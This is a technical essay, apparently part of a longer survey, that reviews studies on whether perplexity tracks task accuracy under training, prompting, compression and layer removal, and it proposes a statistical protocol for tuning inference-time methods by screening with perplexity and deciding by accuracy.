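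In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe a perplexity-capability correspondence, in which models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they reach the same perplexity. They rely on it to draw conclusions about large models from small ones that train in under an hour. The correspondence is a stronger claim than the measurements of Mayilvahanan and colleagues support, because a lower loss on the right answer does not necessarily make it the model's first choice. The results of Du and colleagues support the stronger claim for accuracy, but an earlier study led by Lourie found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably as models grow.

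Perplexity and accuracy also can't move together under every change made at inference time. Raising a model's temperature changes its perplexity but, under greedy decoding, none of its answers. The models in these studies differ because some learned more than others, whereas an inference-time method can lower perplexity without adding any knowledge.

### Fine-tuning every model before the test

Models from different developers do not share the same training data. If one model was trained on thousands of exam questions and another on almost none, the first will score higher on an exam than its perplexity on ordinary text would suggest. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by fine-tuning every model on a benchmark's training problems before scoring it on the test problems.

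The study compared 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks. It trained each model for five passes over the data at each of three learning rates and kept the version that did best on validation problems. It measured perplexity on text from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv written in 2025, after all the models had been released. The measurements were per byte, so that models with different vocabularies could be compared, and left out the Gemma models because the software measured their perplexity unreliably.

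They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. Each range below covers the three text collections.

| Perplexity ranking compared with | τ without fine-tuning | τ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (generated answers) | 0.31 to 0.32 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| Natural Questions (generated answers) | 0.35 to 0.48 | 0.67 to 0.85 |
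| HellaSwag (multiple choice) | 0.62 to 0.68 | 0.78 to 0.89 |
| Mean over all 24 benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

On GSM8K, the model with lower perplexity scored higher in about 66% of pairs before fine-tuning and in 83% to 87% after it. Fine-tuning made less difference on HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible ending for a short description and the link between perplexity and accuracy was already fairly strong. When Zhang and colleagues averaged each model's perplexity over the three collections and its performance over all the benchmarks, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

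The fine-tuning also included the text collections, so it could have created the agreement by making the models more alike. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing perplexity before fine-tuning with benchmark performance after it. For base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, τ still averaged 0.78, so their original perplexity reflected how well they could do. For instruction-tuned models it was only 0.51. Instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores but worsen perplexity on ordinary text, which fits the near-zero correlations in *EvoLM*.

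Fine-tuning probably does more than equalise what the models know about a subject. Zhang and colleagues gave the models no worked examples in the prompt, so some base models may have done badly on GSM8K because they didn't know what form the answer should take. A few passes over the training problems would teach them that. Much of the agreement between perplexity and accuracy could also come from differences in model size. After fine-tuning, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in benchmark scores, and it rose with the compute used to train the models, as perplexity improves with compute.

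### Removing steps from worked examples

The wording of a prompt can be changed without any training. In *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cui, He and colleagues (2025) wrote worked examples for three kinds of math problem and put them in the prompt for the model to imitate. They then removed randomly chosen steps from the examples and measured the perplexity and accuracy of the model's solutions.

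In one of their problems, a class has 40 students, a tenth are absent, and three quarters of those present are in the classroom. The full solution calculates that 4 students are absent, then that 36 are present, then that 27 are in the classroom. If the middle step is left out, the last calculation uses 36 without showing where it came from. A model that imitates the shortened solution has to do two calculations at once, which makes its next token less certain and a mistake more likely.

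| Task | Correlation with Llama 3 8B's accuracy | Correlation with GPT-4o-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Solving linear equations | −0.690 | −0.860 |
| Calculating derivatives | −0.997 | −0.993 |
| Finding the difference between two times | −0.850 | −0.973 |

Perplexity and accuracy got worse together on all three tasks. Llama 3 8B computed the perplexities in both columns, so its perplexities also tracked another model's accuracy with the same examples. Judging by the p-values that Cui and colleagues report, however, the correlations rest on only ten sets of examples for the equations, eight for the derivatives and seven for the times.

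Perplexity here is measured on the model's own output, and it can be low even when a solution is wrong. Measuring it takes no less compute than checking the answers, but requires no answer key. In this case, the changes to the prompt made the reasoning harder, and the model became more uncertain.

Cui and colleagues used this result to build a method that tries removing each step in turn, keeps the removal that leaves the lowest perplexity on a few dozen practice questions, and merges the lost calculation into a neighbouring step. With four steps instead of seven, four of the five models tested solved linear equations about as accurately as before, but Llama 3 8B did worse. Removing steps at random or asking the model to be concise generally lowered accuracy much more for a similar reduction in tokens.

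### Small changes to the training text

Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, made much smaller changes to one model and found a weaker link. They trained Llama 3 8B further on scientific abstracts, news or YouTube comments, and added copies of the sentences in which a related word replaced a noun, verb or adjective. "The tired coach ran home" might become "The tired trainer ran home". To keep the amount of training equal, they trained comparison versions on the same sentences repeated unchanged. This produced 96 models in all.

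One study measured each model's perplexity on held-out text, then fine-tuned the model further and measured its accuracy on seven classification tasks, such as detecting spam or recognising emotions. The correlation between improvement in perplexity and improvement in accuracy was 0.38 when a language model chose the replacement words and 0.30 when they came from a dictionary. Differences in perplexity therefore accounted for only about 14% and 9% of the variation in accuracy gains. Some models improved on both measures, some got worse on both, and others improved on one but got worse on the other.

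The scientific abstracts are an example of that last group. Replacing verbs in them made perplexity worse on average, but replacing verbs with broader terms, such as "moved" for "ran", raised average accuracy by 4.5 points. Much of that gain may come from one task, the language-understanding test GLUE. Iyer and Shani report a rise of 30.9 points on GLUE, enough to add 4.4 points to an average over seven tasks. Accuracy was a noisy measure in this experiment, which partly explains its weak correlation with perplexity.

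### Compression and the order of the options

Compression reduces the computing resources needed to run a trained model. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, pruning removes weights or whole layers, and low-rank compression replaces a large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones. Developers commonly check the compressed model by measuring its perplexity on Wikipedia text.

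A multiple-choice score depends on the order of the options' probabilities, while perplexity depends on how large the probabilities are. Suppose a question has a correct ending of ten tokens, and the model picks the ending with the lowest total loss. These invented numbers compare two compressed versions of the model:

| Version | Loss on the correct ending | Loss on the best wrong ending | Perplexity of the correct ending | Choice |
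|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0 | 13.5 | 3.32 | right |
| Compressed, version A | 15.0 | 16.5 | 4.48 | right |
| Compressed, version B | 12.8 | 12.6 | 3.60 | wrong |

Version A damages both endings equally and keeps their order. Version B has much lower perplexity than A but puts the wrong ending first.

In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) applied four low-rank methods to Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Xu then measured how closely perplexity on Wikipedia text moved with accuracy on six benchmarks.

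| Benchmark | What the model scores | Correlation between perplexity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | whole endings | 0.77 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | whole answers | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | whole answers | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | whole answers | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | whole sentences | 0.45 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | one token | 0.20 |

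Xu gives three reasons for the spread. First, scoring a whole ending adds up the losses of many tokens, which is close to what perplexity does, while BoolQ compares only two tokens. Second, WinoGrande excludes questions that a program could answer from surface patterns, so fluency is less of a clue to the answer. Third, continuing an everyday description depends on the same knowledge as predicting ordinary text, whereas the wrong answers to a science question can be as fluent as the right one.

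These reasons are plausible, but six benchmarks are too few to test them separately. Only BoolQ uses one token, and only WinoGrande went through that particular filter. HellaSwag's wrong endings were also chosen to fool a program, yet it has the highest correlation of the six, so filtering alone does not remove the correlation. None of the six requires the model to write a solution.

### Quantised and pruned models that write their answers

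In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compressed the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with four quantisation methods and two pruning methods, then tested the compressed models on both kinds of task. For classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a financial sentence, they compared the probabilities of supplied labels. For the four question-answering tasks, three about figures in financial reports and tables and one using exam questions, the model wrote out its reasoning by greedy decoding. Another language model marked the answers to the three tasks without fixed options, and it agreed with a human marker on 91.4% of them.

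The table orders the versions by perplexity on Wikipedia text. The third column gives the rise in log-perplexity over the original model.

| Version | Perplexity | Rise in log-perplexity | Classification score | Written numerical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.22 | | 65.4 | 62.7 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 0.015 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 0.037 | 64.7 | 57.2 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 0.054 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
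| RTN | 7.96 | 0.098 | 61.7 | 57.6 |
| SparseGPT (half the weights removed) | 9.57 | 0.282 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| Wanda (half the weights removed) | 18.17 | 0.923 | 46.5 | 21.9 |

Ranking the six compressed versions by perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by classification performance. For written answers, the perplexity ranking was right for 13 of the 15 pairs. Both mistakes involved GPTQ. Its log-perplexity was only 0.017 lower than AWQ's, but it scored lower on all four question-answering tasks, by 3.8 points on average. The other misordered pair, GPTQ and RTN, differed by 0.061 and had almost equal scores. Every pair that differed by more than 0.07 in log-perplexity was in the right order.

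GPTQ's perplexity may also make it look better than it is. GPTQ uses sample text to decide how to round the weights, and here both the sample and the perplexity test came from Wikipedia. AWQ used the same sample, but only to set scaling factors. Anyone who tunes a method and measures its perplexity on the same kind of text runs the same risk.

Pruning also caused a fault that perplexity on a fixed text can't detect. The original models reached the 2,048-token limit on fewer than 4% of questions, but the most heavily damaged version reached it on about 45%, usually because it repeated itself or strayed from the problem. Under teacher forcing, the text ends where the reference ends, so perplexity never penalises a model for failing to stop.

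### Removing single layers

*The Perplexity Trap* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, reports the worst result for perplexity as a predictor of accuracy. It tested 64 models, each made by removing one layer from Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B, which have 32 layers each. It measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and its accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems, with five worked examples in the prompt. The rank correlation between the change in perplexity and the change in accuracy was −0.083 for Llama and 0.073 for Mistral.

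Removing layer 11 of Llama raised perplexity the least, from 15.31 to 16.05, so a developer pruning by perplexity would remove that layer first. But removing it lowered GSM8K accuracy from 48% to 22%. Removing layer 10, 8, 12 or 9, which had the next smallest effects on perplexity, lowered accuracy by 17 to 28 points.

With only 32 layers per model, a correlation near zero is compatible with a moderate true correlation, about −0.4 for Llama. Testing on only 100 problems also adds noise, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The finding about the middle layers is firmer, because the 26-point drop in accuracy is about four times its standard error. In Mistral, accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points for each of the five layers that looked safest.

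Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a likely cause. They also removed single layers, then tested the models on only the first answer token of 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B sharply lowered both the log-probability of the correct token and the share of sums on which it ranked first. GSM8K accuracy fell at about the same layers, while scores for summarising news articles stayed largely stable. So log-probability reflected the damage when the researchers measured it on tokens that depend on the arithmetic.

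They then removed a quarter of the layers and fine-tuned the models on answers written by the original, unpruned versions. Llama recovered about 90% of its original accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write the answer. Even after fine-tuning on solutions to GSM8K's own training problems, it solved 51.5% of the test problems, compared with 79.3% before pruning.

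### Which conditions matter most

The table compares the experiments that tested written answers to math or numerical questions.

| Experiment | How the versions differed | Text used for perplexity | Link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | size and length of training | training text | very strong |
| Zhang and colleagues, no fine-tuning | developer, size and training data | general text | weak |
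| Zhang and colleagues, after fine-tuning | the same, with equal preparation | general text | strong |
| Cui and colleagues | steps in the worked examples | the model's own solutions | strong, from few points |
| Ye and colleagues | compression method | Wikipedia | right for large gaps only |
| *The Perplexity Trap* | one missing layer | Wikipedia | none found |

Perplexity can still track accuracy when models have to write out their answers. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, loss had a stronger rank correlation with accuracy on GSM8K, which requires written answers (−0.975), than on the multiple-choice test MMLU (−0.804). But the link is more fragile for written answers. Ye and colleagues tested the same six compressed versions on both kinds of task, and perplexity was misleading only on the written ones.

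The size of the difference in perplexity probably matters more. Over a whole training run, or between a pruned model and a quantised one, perplexity changes so much that accuracy usually moves with it. When Geng and colleagues put the answers in a kNN-LM's datastore, perplexity on the answers fell more than tenfold and every score rose. Removing layer 11 from Llama raised log-perplexity by only 0.047, and a change that small can mask a loss of arithmetic ability because the model predicts ordinary words almost as well as before.

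Perplexity on Wikipedia text tracked accuracy worst in the two experiments that altered an already trained model. Measuring perplexity on text from the task works better, but the text must also match the task in difficulty. In the parity experiment, perplexity tracked accuracy almost perfectly on strings of familiar lengths, but on longer strings, lower perplexity went with lower accuracy.

Shared training data is the only condition that an inference-time method always meets, because every setting runs the same model. Roster of Experts also met the condition of measuring perplexity on task text, if its tuner scored worked math solutions. But the model had to write its answers, and the differences between settings were probably small. If OLMoE started at a perplexity of 10 on Wikipedia text, the 10.5-billion-parameter claim implies a fall of only about 0.07 in log-perplexity, close to the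 gap below which perplexity was an unreliable guide to the quantised models.

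## Choosing a validation metric for an inference-time method

The goal of tuning an inference-time method is to find the setting that lets the model solve the most new problems. One can estimate this directly, by having the model answer validation problems and checking how many are correct, or use a proxy that takes less compute, such as perplexity on reference solutions. Accuracy is noisy on a small set of problems, but testing more problems reduces the noise. Perplexity is less noisy but may favour the wrong setting, and testing more problems does not fix that because perplexity doesn't measure accuracy.

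### What each metric costs and how steady it is

Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025), in *From Understanding to Generation*, found that a model with 6.9 billion parameters, running on one graphics card, took 27 minutes to write answers to GSM8K and 4 minutes to score the reference solutions. At those speeds, comparing 50 settings would take about 23 hours by accuracy and a little over 3 hours by likelihood. The saving grows with the length of the answers. On code problems, where the model could write up to 2,048 tokens, scoring was on average 176 times faster than writing.

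Perplexity is also much steadier than accuracy. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) compared 25 models of about a billion parameters, each trained on a different text collection. It defined signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, and noise as how much a single model's score fluctuated between copies saved near the end of training. It then divided signal by noise for both the usual task score, such as accuracy, and the log-loss on the correct answer, averaged per byte of text instead of per token.

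| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio of the usual score | Signal-to-noise ratio of the log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | 1.9 | 88.6 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |

Log-loss has its biggest advantage over accuracy on tasks where the model must write a solution. Models this small solve few such problems, so their accuracies can't differ much.

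Heineman and colleagues also checked how often a metric ranks two training collections the same way with 150-million-parameter models as with billion-parameter ones. On GSM8K, accuracy ranked 46% of pairs the same way, and log-loss 77%. Because this test compares each metric only with itself at a larger scale, it shows that log-loss ranks collections more consistently than accuracy, but not whether its rankings match the share of problems the models solve. A metric that only measured how closely a model's wording resembled the reference could do equally well.

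### How much luck a small accuracy test contains

Suppose a model solves 70% of problems. On 100 validation problems, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} = 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. Now suppose 50 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and their errors are independent. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The best setting would therefore score about 80%, a gain of 10 points that comes entirely from luck.

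Testing every setting on the same problems removes some of this luck, because an easy set of problems raises every score. The remaining luck comes from problems that one setting gets right and another gets wrong. If a setting and the unmodified model differ in this way on a share $d$ of the $n$ problems, and are equally accurate overall, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If they differ on 10% of 100 problems, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the best of 50 equally good settings would still appear to beat the unmodified model by about 7 points.

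### When a proxy beats a small accuracy test

In practice, some settings really are better than others, and the tuner has to find them through the noise. Suppose the true accuracies of the settings have a standard deviation of 1 point around that of the unmodified model, and each setting differs from it on 10% of problems. On $n$ problems, the noise then has a variance of $1000/n$ in squared points, compared with a variance of 1 for the true differences. The correlation between measured and true accuracy is

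$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{1 + 1000/n}}$$

which is 0.30 for 100 problems. It takes about 333 problems to reach 0.5. When a tuner picks the best of 50 settings, the expected true gain is 2.25 points multiplied by this correlation.

| Accuracy measured on | Correlation with true accuracy | Apparent gain of the winner | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 problems | 0.22 | 10.3 points | 0.5 points |
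| 100 problems | 0.30 | 7.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 333 problems | 0.50 | 4.5 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 problems | 0.71 | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |

A proxy that has a correlation of 0.5 with true accuracy gives an expected gain of 1.1 points, the same as an accuracy test on 333 problems. It is therefore a better metric than accuracy on 100 problems and a worse one than accuracy on 1,000. The table also shows that with 100 problems, about nine tenths of the apparent gain is due to chance, so nobody should report the winning setting's validation score as its performance.

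The calculation assumes that true accuracies and measurement errors both follow bell curves, that the errors are independent of each other and of the true accuracies, and that the 50 settings are drawn independently. Real searches break the last assumption. The optimiser that Zibakhsh and colleagues used for Roster of Experts proposes settings similar to those that have already scored well, so many of its trials have similar measurement errors and true accuracies.

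The number of problems needed depends heavily on the assumed spread of true accuracies. If their standard deviation were 3 points instead of 1, a correlation of 0.5 would require only 37 problems. If the standard deviation stayed at 1 point but each setting differed from the unmodified model on 20% of problems instead of 10%, the requirement would double from 333 to 667. A small accuracy test can therefore eliminate harmful settings, such as a routing temperature that is far too high, but it can't reliably rank the good ones.

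A proxy's correlation with accuracy, unlike the sample size, is unknown in advance. In the experiments in earlier sections, the correlation between perplexity and accuracy ranged from almost perfect to none, and the weak results were mostly among altered versions of one trained model. Anyone who tunes a method using perplexity alone is assuming a correlation they have not measured.

### Likelihood of the reference answer

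Someone tuning a method can measure the probability the model assigns to the task's correct answers instead of its perplexity on general text. Hangya and colleagues tested how well this probability tracks the accuracy of the answers the model generates. They measured both at several points during the training of eight models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives the correlation between the two over the course of training, averaged over the models. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, SQuAD contains questions about a supplied passage, and HumanEval contains tasks that require writing short programs.

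| Task | What the program scores | Correlation with generated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | worked solution | 0.81 |
| GSM8K | final number only | 0.13 |
| SQuAD | short answer | 0.19 |
| HumanEval | program | −0.19 |
| TriviaQA | short answer | −0.58 |

Likelihood did well on worked math solutions, the case closest to tuning a method for math. It also ranked the models on GSM8K in nearly the same order as accuracy did (rank correlation 0.90), although the reported p-value implies a comparison of only about five models. On TriviaQA, the likelihood of the correct answers fell as training continued while accuracy rose, and Hangya and colleagues could not explain why. Their copies also differ in how much they have learned, whereas changing an inference-time method's settings does not affect what the model has learned. The 0.81 therefore probably overstates how well likelihood would guide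 tuning.

Scoring only the final number leaves out the routine tokens, but it also leaves out the reasoning. If the number comes straight after the question, the model has to do the whole calculation in one step, and if it comes after the reference solution, the model can almost copy it from the previous line.

Hangya and colleagues measured how often a model rated the correct answer more likely than several wrong ones. This measure had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.87 with generated accuracy on TriviaQA, SQuAD and HumanEval, the three tasks where likelihood alone did badly. A change that makes a model less confident in every answer lowers the likelihood of the correct one but doesn't affect this comparison. On GSM8K the comparison did worse than likelihood alone, with a correlation of 0.71, because the models learned early to reject the wrong options. It also took half as long as generating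 the answers, so it saved much less time than likelihood alone.

A model can assign the right answer a higher likelihood than the alternatives and still not generate it. *Speculative Refinement* and *daVinci-LLM*, both from 2026, found cases where the choice of test affects the comparison. In *daVinci-LLM*, OLMo-2-7B did slightly better than Qwen-2.5-3B when the test compared likelihoods, but worse when the models wrote their answers. The paper attributes such reversals to how many question-and-answer pairs each model saw in training. That explanation cannot apply to two settings of the same model, which share all their training.

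A more basic problem for inference-time methods is that perplexity may not depend on the setting being chosen. *Speculative Refinement* (2026) studies a diffusion language model, where one such setting is the number of revision steps. Likelihood scoring took a quarter of the compute that generation did, but it uses a single pass of the model, so the score was the same for every number of steps. For the same reason, perplexity cannot help choose how many solutions to sample before a majority vote.

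Top-p sampling has the opposite problem. It sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, so the loss is infinite if the reference solution contains even one of them. Someone who tuned top-p using perplexity computed after this cut would almost always conclude that it should be off, regardless of its effect on correctness.

### Likelihood as a development measure

Model developers use the likelihood of reference answers to make decisions, mostly when accuracy gives no information. *Interdomain Attention* (2026) compares two models with 1.3 billion parameters that carry information forward through a text in different ways. The paper's proposed design gave the reference answers a higher average likelihood in all 14 settings tested. In a phone book lookup task, neither model gave a single correct answer, yet the new design's log-likelihood was higher by 0.51 to 2.90 per answer. An advantage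 of 2.90 makes the correct answer about 18 times more probable. This may be an early sign of an ability that a larger model would have, but it makes no difference to users of either model, since the answers are still wrong.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, uses log-loss per byte on reference answers in experiments with models under about a billion parameters, which often do no better than chance on math and code. For large models, it uses ordinary task scores. Inference-time methods usually run on models that can already solve a good share of the problems, so by the same reasoning, people tuning them should use accuracy for the final choice of settings.

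Likelihood can also be used to predict the accuracy of written answers across models trained with very different amounts of compute. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and Miranda (2025) used models trained with less compute to predict how often a model trained with more would produce at least one correct answer in several attempts. The likelihood of reference solutions predicted this about as well as training compute did, and its fitted relation was stable over a much wider range of model sizes. This fits the pattern that large differences in likelihood are informative, but someone tuning a single model is usually comparing small ones.

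Another option is to score only part of the reference text. LongPPL scores only the tokens that depend on distant context. *Olmo 3* includes a "masked perplexity", measured on chat conversations, that counts only the tokens that are hard to learn. For math, the natural choice is to score the results of calculations. GSM8K's reference solutions mark each calculation, so a program can find the results without manual labelling.

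Averaging the loss over only the calculated numbers in a solution would still mix accuracy with confidence. Someone tuning the method could instead count the solutions in which every calculated number is the model's top prediction. This count needs only one pass over the text, does not change when only the model's confidence changes, and excludes any solution with a wrong number. However, the model still sees correct earlier steps, and the count does not test whether it would choose the right calculations when writing its own solution. The count needs to be checked against the accuracy of the model's generated answers before anyone relies on it.

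### Reward models and statistics of sampled answers

Reward-model scores tracked accuracy well in *EvoLM*, but a reward model can score answers only after the model under test has written them. If a program can check those answers against an answer key, that is faster and more reliable, so reward models are mainly useful for tasks without a checkable answer.

Metrics that require generating and scoring answers also take time to compute. In *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (Zhang and Li, 2027), generating the answers for one version of a model took 6 to 12 minutes on a graphics card, and scoring them with an eight-billion-parameter reward model took about 30 minutes.

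They wanted to avoid this effort when deciding where to use best-of-N, a method that samples N answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. They tested 56 combinations of model, training method and task, all in math or code, and sampled 64 answers to each of 200 problems at three temperatures. They computed simple statistics from these answers and used them to predict how much best-of-N would improve accuracy over a single answer.

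A formula using four statistics ranked the combinations by gain, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The statistics were how much the size of the majority varied between problems, the typical entropy of the answers, how much the answers varied in length, and how early the first correct answer appeared. Entropy is zero when all 64 samples give the same answer and high when they are spread over many answers.

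A simpler formula would have done about as well. On 50 of the combinations, the average entropy of the answers alone reached 0.889, compared with 0.890 for all four statistics together. The average log-probability of the generated tokens reached only 0.56, and the average reward-model score 0.57. These last two figures come from slightly different sets of combinations, but the gap is large.

Best-of-N can only help if the samples differ, and entropy measures how much they differ, not whether they are right. A model that gives the same wrong answer 64 times has the same entropy as one that gives the same right answer 64 times. Answer statistics are therefore useful for deciding where extra samples will help, but they are a poor way to choose the setting with the highest accuracy.

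The prediction also failed when the method or task changed. For majority voting, which uses no reward model, an earlier version of the formula had a rank correlation of 0.00. After fitting on math alone, the rank correlation on code was −0.56. Zhang and Li point out that their program treated two pieces of code as the same answer if they had the same function name and inputs, even when they behaved differently.

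### Why perplexity of generated text is no remedy

Perplexity can be computed on the model's own answers instead of on reference text, so that it reflects what the model writes. This needs no answer key, and for some prompt changes the result tracks accuracy. But tuning a method to lower this perplexity favours settings that make the answers more predictable, which is easy to do without making them more correct.

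Lowering the temperature is one of them. Take a position where the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the unmodified model scores whatever token comes out:

| Sampling temperature | Chance of writing each token | Perplexity of the written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 2.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 1.98 |
| close to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1.67 |

The perplexity falls at each step, whichever of the three tokens is correct. Minimising it would always lead to greedy decoding, even if the most probable token were wrong.

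Top-p sampling has the same effect on real text. In *CoBit*, Batzolis, Girolami and Ambrogioni (2026) had a small conventional model write news sentences and scored them with GPT-2 Large. Perplexity fell from 61.2 at a top-p of 0.98 to 52.8 at 0.95 and 43.0 at 0.90, while real sentences from the same collection scored 53.1. At 0.90, the generated text was easier to predict than human writing, and also less varied.

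Repetition lowers perplexity because a model that has seen a sentence several times predicts the next copy almost perfectly. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in tests of activation steering, an inference-time method that changes a model's internal values to push its text towards a topic. The tests covered 48 combinations of model and method, with prompting and fine-tuning among the methods. A separate model with 13 billion parameters measured the text's perplexity, and a larger one rated its fluency from 0 to 2. On 1,200 examples, these fluency ratings agreed fairly well with those of human raters.

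The rank correlation between perplexity and fluency was zero. One steered model, told to write about carrots, kept repeating a sentence about being a carrot, so its text had low perplexity but very low fluency. Fine-tuned models tended to write more inventive prose, which was fluent but had higher perplexity. The share of distinct words in each text tracked fluency much better, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Macocco and colleagues doubt that this measure would still work for methods that do subtler damage. It would also be of little use for math problems, since a solution with varied wording can still be wrong.

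### A protocol for tuning

No single metric is both cheap and faithful, so the sensible approach is to use the cheap one to shorten the list and the faithful one to make the choice:

1. Set aside the test problems, and include the unmodified model among the candidates.
2. Screen all the settings by perplexity on worked solutions to problems like those the method will face.
3. Have the model write answers with the best ten or so, all on the same few hundred problems, and rank them by accuracy.
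4. Do the same with a few settings that had poor perplexity, to check that perplexity and accuracy agree.
5. Run the winner and the unmodified model once on the test problems, and report the difference with an interval.

We can use the assumptions of the earlier worked example to estimate how much screening helps. Suppose the tuner can generate at most 5,000 written solutions in total, and computing perplexity takes almost no compute in comparison.

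| Plan | Expected true gain |
|---|---|
| Test all 50 settings on 100 problems each | 0.7 points |
| Test 10 settings, picked at random, on 500 problems each | 0.9 points |
| Screen with a proxy whose correlation is 0.5, then test 10 settings on 500 problems | 1.4 points |
| The same, with a proxy whose correlation is −0.3 | 0.4 points |

Screening with a moderately good proxy doubles the gain. Even picking ten settings at random beats testing all fifty, because testing each setting on more problems helps more than testing more settings. A proxy that tends to rank worse settings higher does worse than a random choice, which is why step 4 is needed.

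When screening settings by perplexity, the choice of text matters more than the amount. For a kNN-LM, perplexity on encyclopedia articles and textbooks favoured retrieval, but tuning for perplexity on the answers to the questions would have turned retrieval off. A reasoning model that writes long solutions should be screened on similar solutions. The unmodified model can generate these, and the tuner can keep the ones with correct final answers. Such text favours settings close to the original model and covers only problems the model can already solve, so it is better for rejecting harmful settings than for finding improvements.

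If the model will use greedy decoding, the tuner can also apply temperature scaling to each setting before comparing them, which removes some of the perplexity difference due to confidence alone. Settings that don't affect perplexity have to skip the screening step.

The agreement check should use settings from both ends of the perplexity ranking. The ten remaining settings all have low perplexity, and in the worked example a correlation of 0.5 across all 50 settings shrinks to about 0.26 among them, even without noise in the accuracy test. Comparing the five settings with the lowest perplexity against the five with the highest makes the relationship much easier to detect. The two groups' true accuracies should differ by about 1.7 points, and a test on 500 problems measures that difference with a standard error of about 1 point.

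This adds only five settings to the evaluation, but it is a weak test. It will usually detect a case where lower perplexity goes with much lower accuracy, but it cannot confirm that perplexity is a slightly helpful proxy. If the settings with poor perplexity are as accurate as those that passed the screen, the tuner should drop the screening step and use the remaining compute to measure accuracy.

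*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) kept whole benchmarks out of development decisions and reports that gains on the development benchmarks largely carried over to the held-out ones. For the next generation of models, *Olmo 3* held out four benchmarks and, to reduce noise, replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where possible. It also dropped yes-or-no benchmarks such as BoolQ, because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no.

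Even a full test set may be too small to detect the gains from tuning. If two settings differ in correctness on 10% of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 1.7 points either way, so it would usually include zero if the true gain were 1.4 points. Pooling several similar benchmarks could provide the roughly 3,800 problems needed to narrow the interval to 1 point either way.

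### An example of tuning on accuracy

*CoBit* follows most of these steps to choose a score temperature, a setting that could not have been chosen using likelihood. CoBit is a 130-million-parameter diffusion model that represents each token as a string of bits. For math, it writes a short Python program, and the answer counts as correct if the program returns the right number. Batzolis and colleagues wanted to sharpen its output with the score temperature, which exaggerates each step the sampler takes towards the predicted text.

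They chose the temperature and three other sampler settings by accuracy on held-out problems from TinyGSM, the model's synthetic training dataset, and only then ran the chosen combination on GSM8K. GSM8K accuracy rose from 28.1% to 35.3%, with no change to the weights or the number of steps.

The gain in accuracy was 7.1 points, with a 95% interval from 5.1 to 9.2. The interval comes from a paired bootstrap, which draws 1,319 problems at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, and computes the difference in accuracy between the two settings on those problems. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval.

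Pairing narrowed the interval to 2 points either way. It would have been about 3.5 if the two settings had run on separate sets of problems of the same size. The paired interval's width implies that the settings gave different results on about 15% of the problems, somewhat more than the 10% in the worked example.

Generating answers also revealed a sampling failure that reference likelihood could not detect. With a score temperature of 0.5 and the original sampler, accuracy fell to 2.7% because the last step overshot and flipped bits that the model had already settled. Leaving the last step unsharpened raised accuracy to 34.6%. Both runs used the same weights, so any likelihood computed without running the sampler was also the same.

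The other temperatures tested with the corrected sampler scored 34.6% and 35.1% on the test problems, too close to the 35.3% at temperature 0.3 to tell which is best. There is strong evidence that moderate sharpening helps this model, but only weak evidence that 0.3 is the best value.

Batzolis and colleagues state that their intervals reflect the choice of test problems but not the randomness in sampling, because they generated the answers with one random seed. The intervals also leave out differences between training runs and the chance that other validation problems would have led to different settings. A tuner can measure the randomness in sampling by running the two finalists with several seeds. Measuring the effect of the validation problems requires repeating the whole search on different ones, which takes as much compute as the original search each time.
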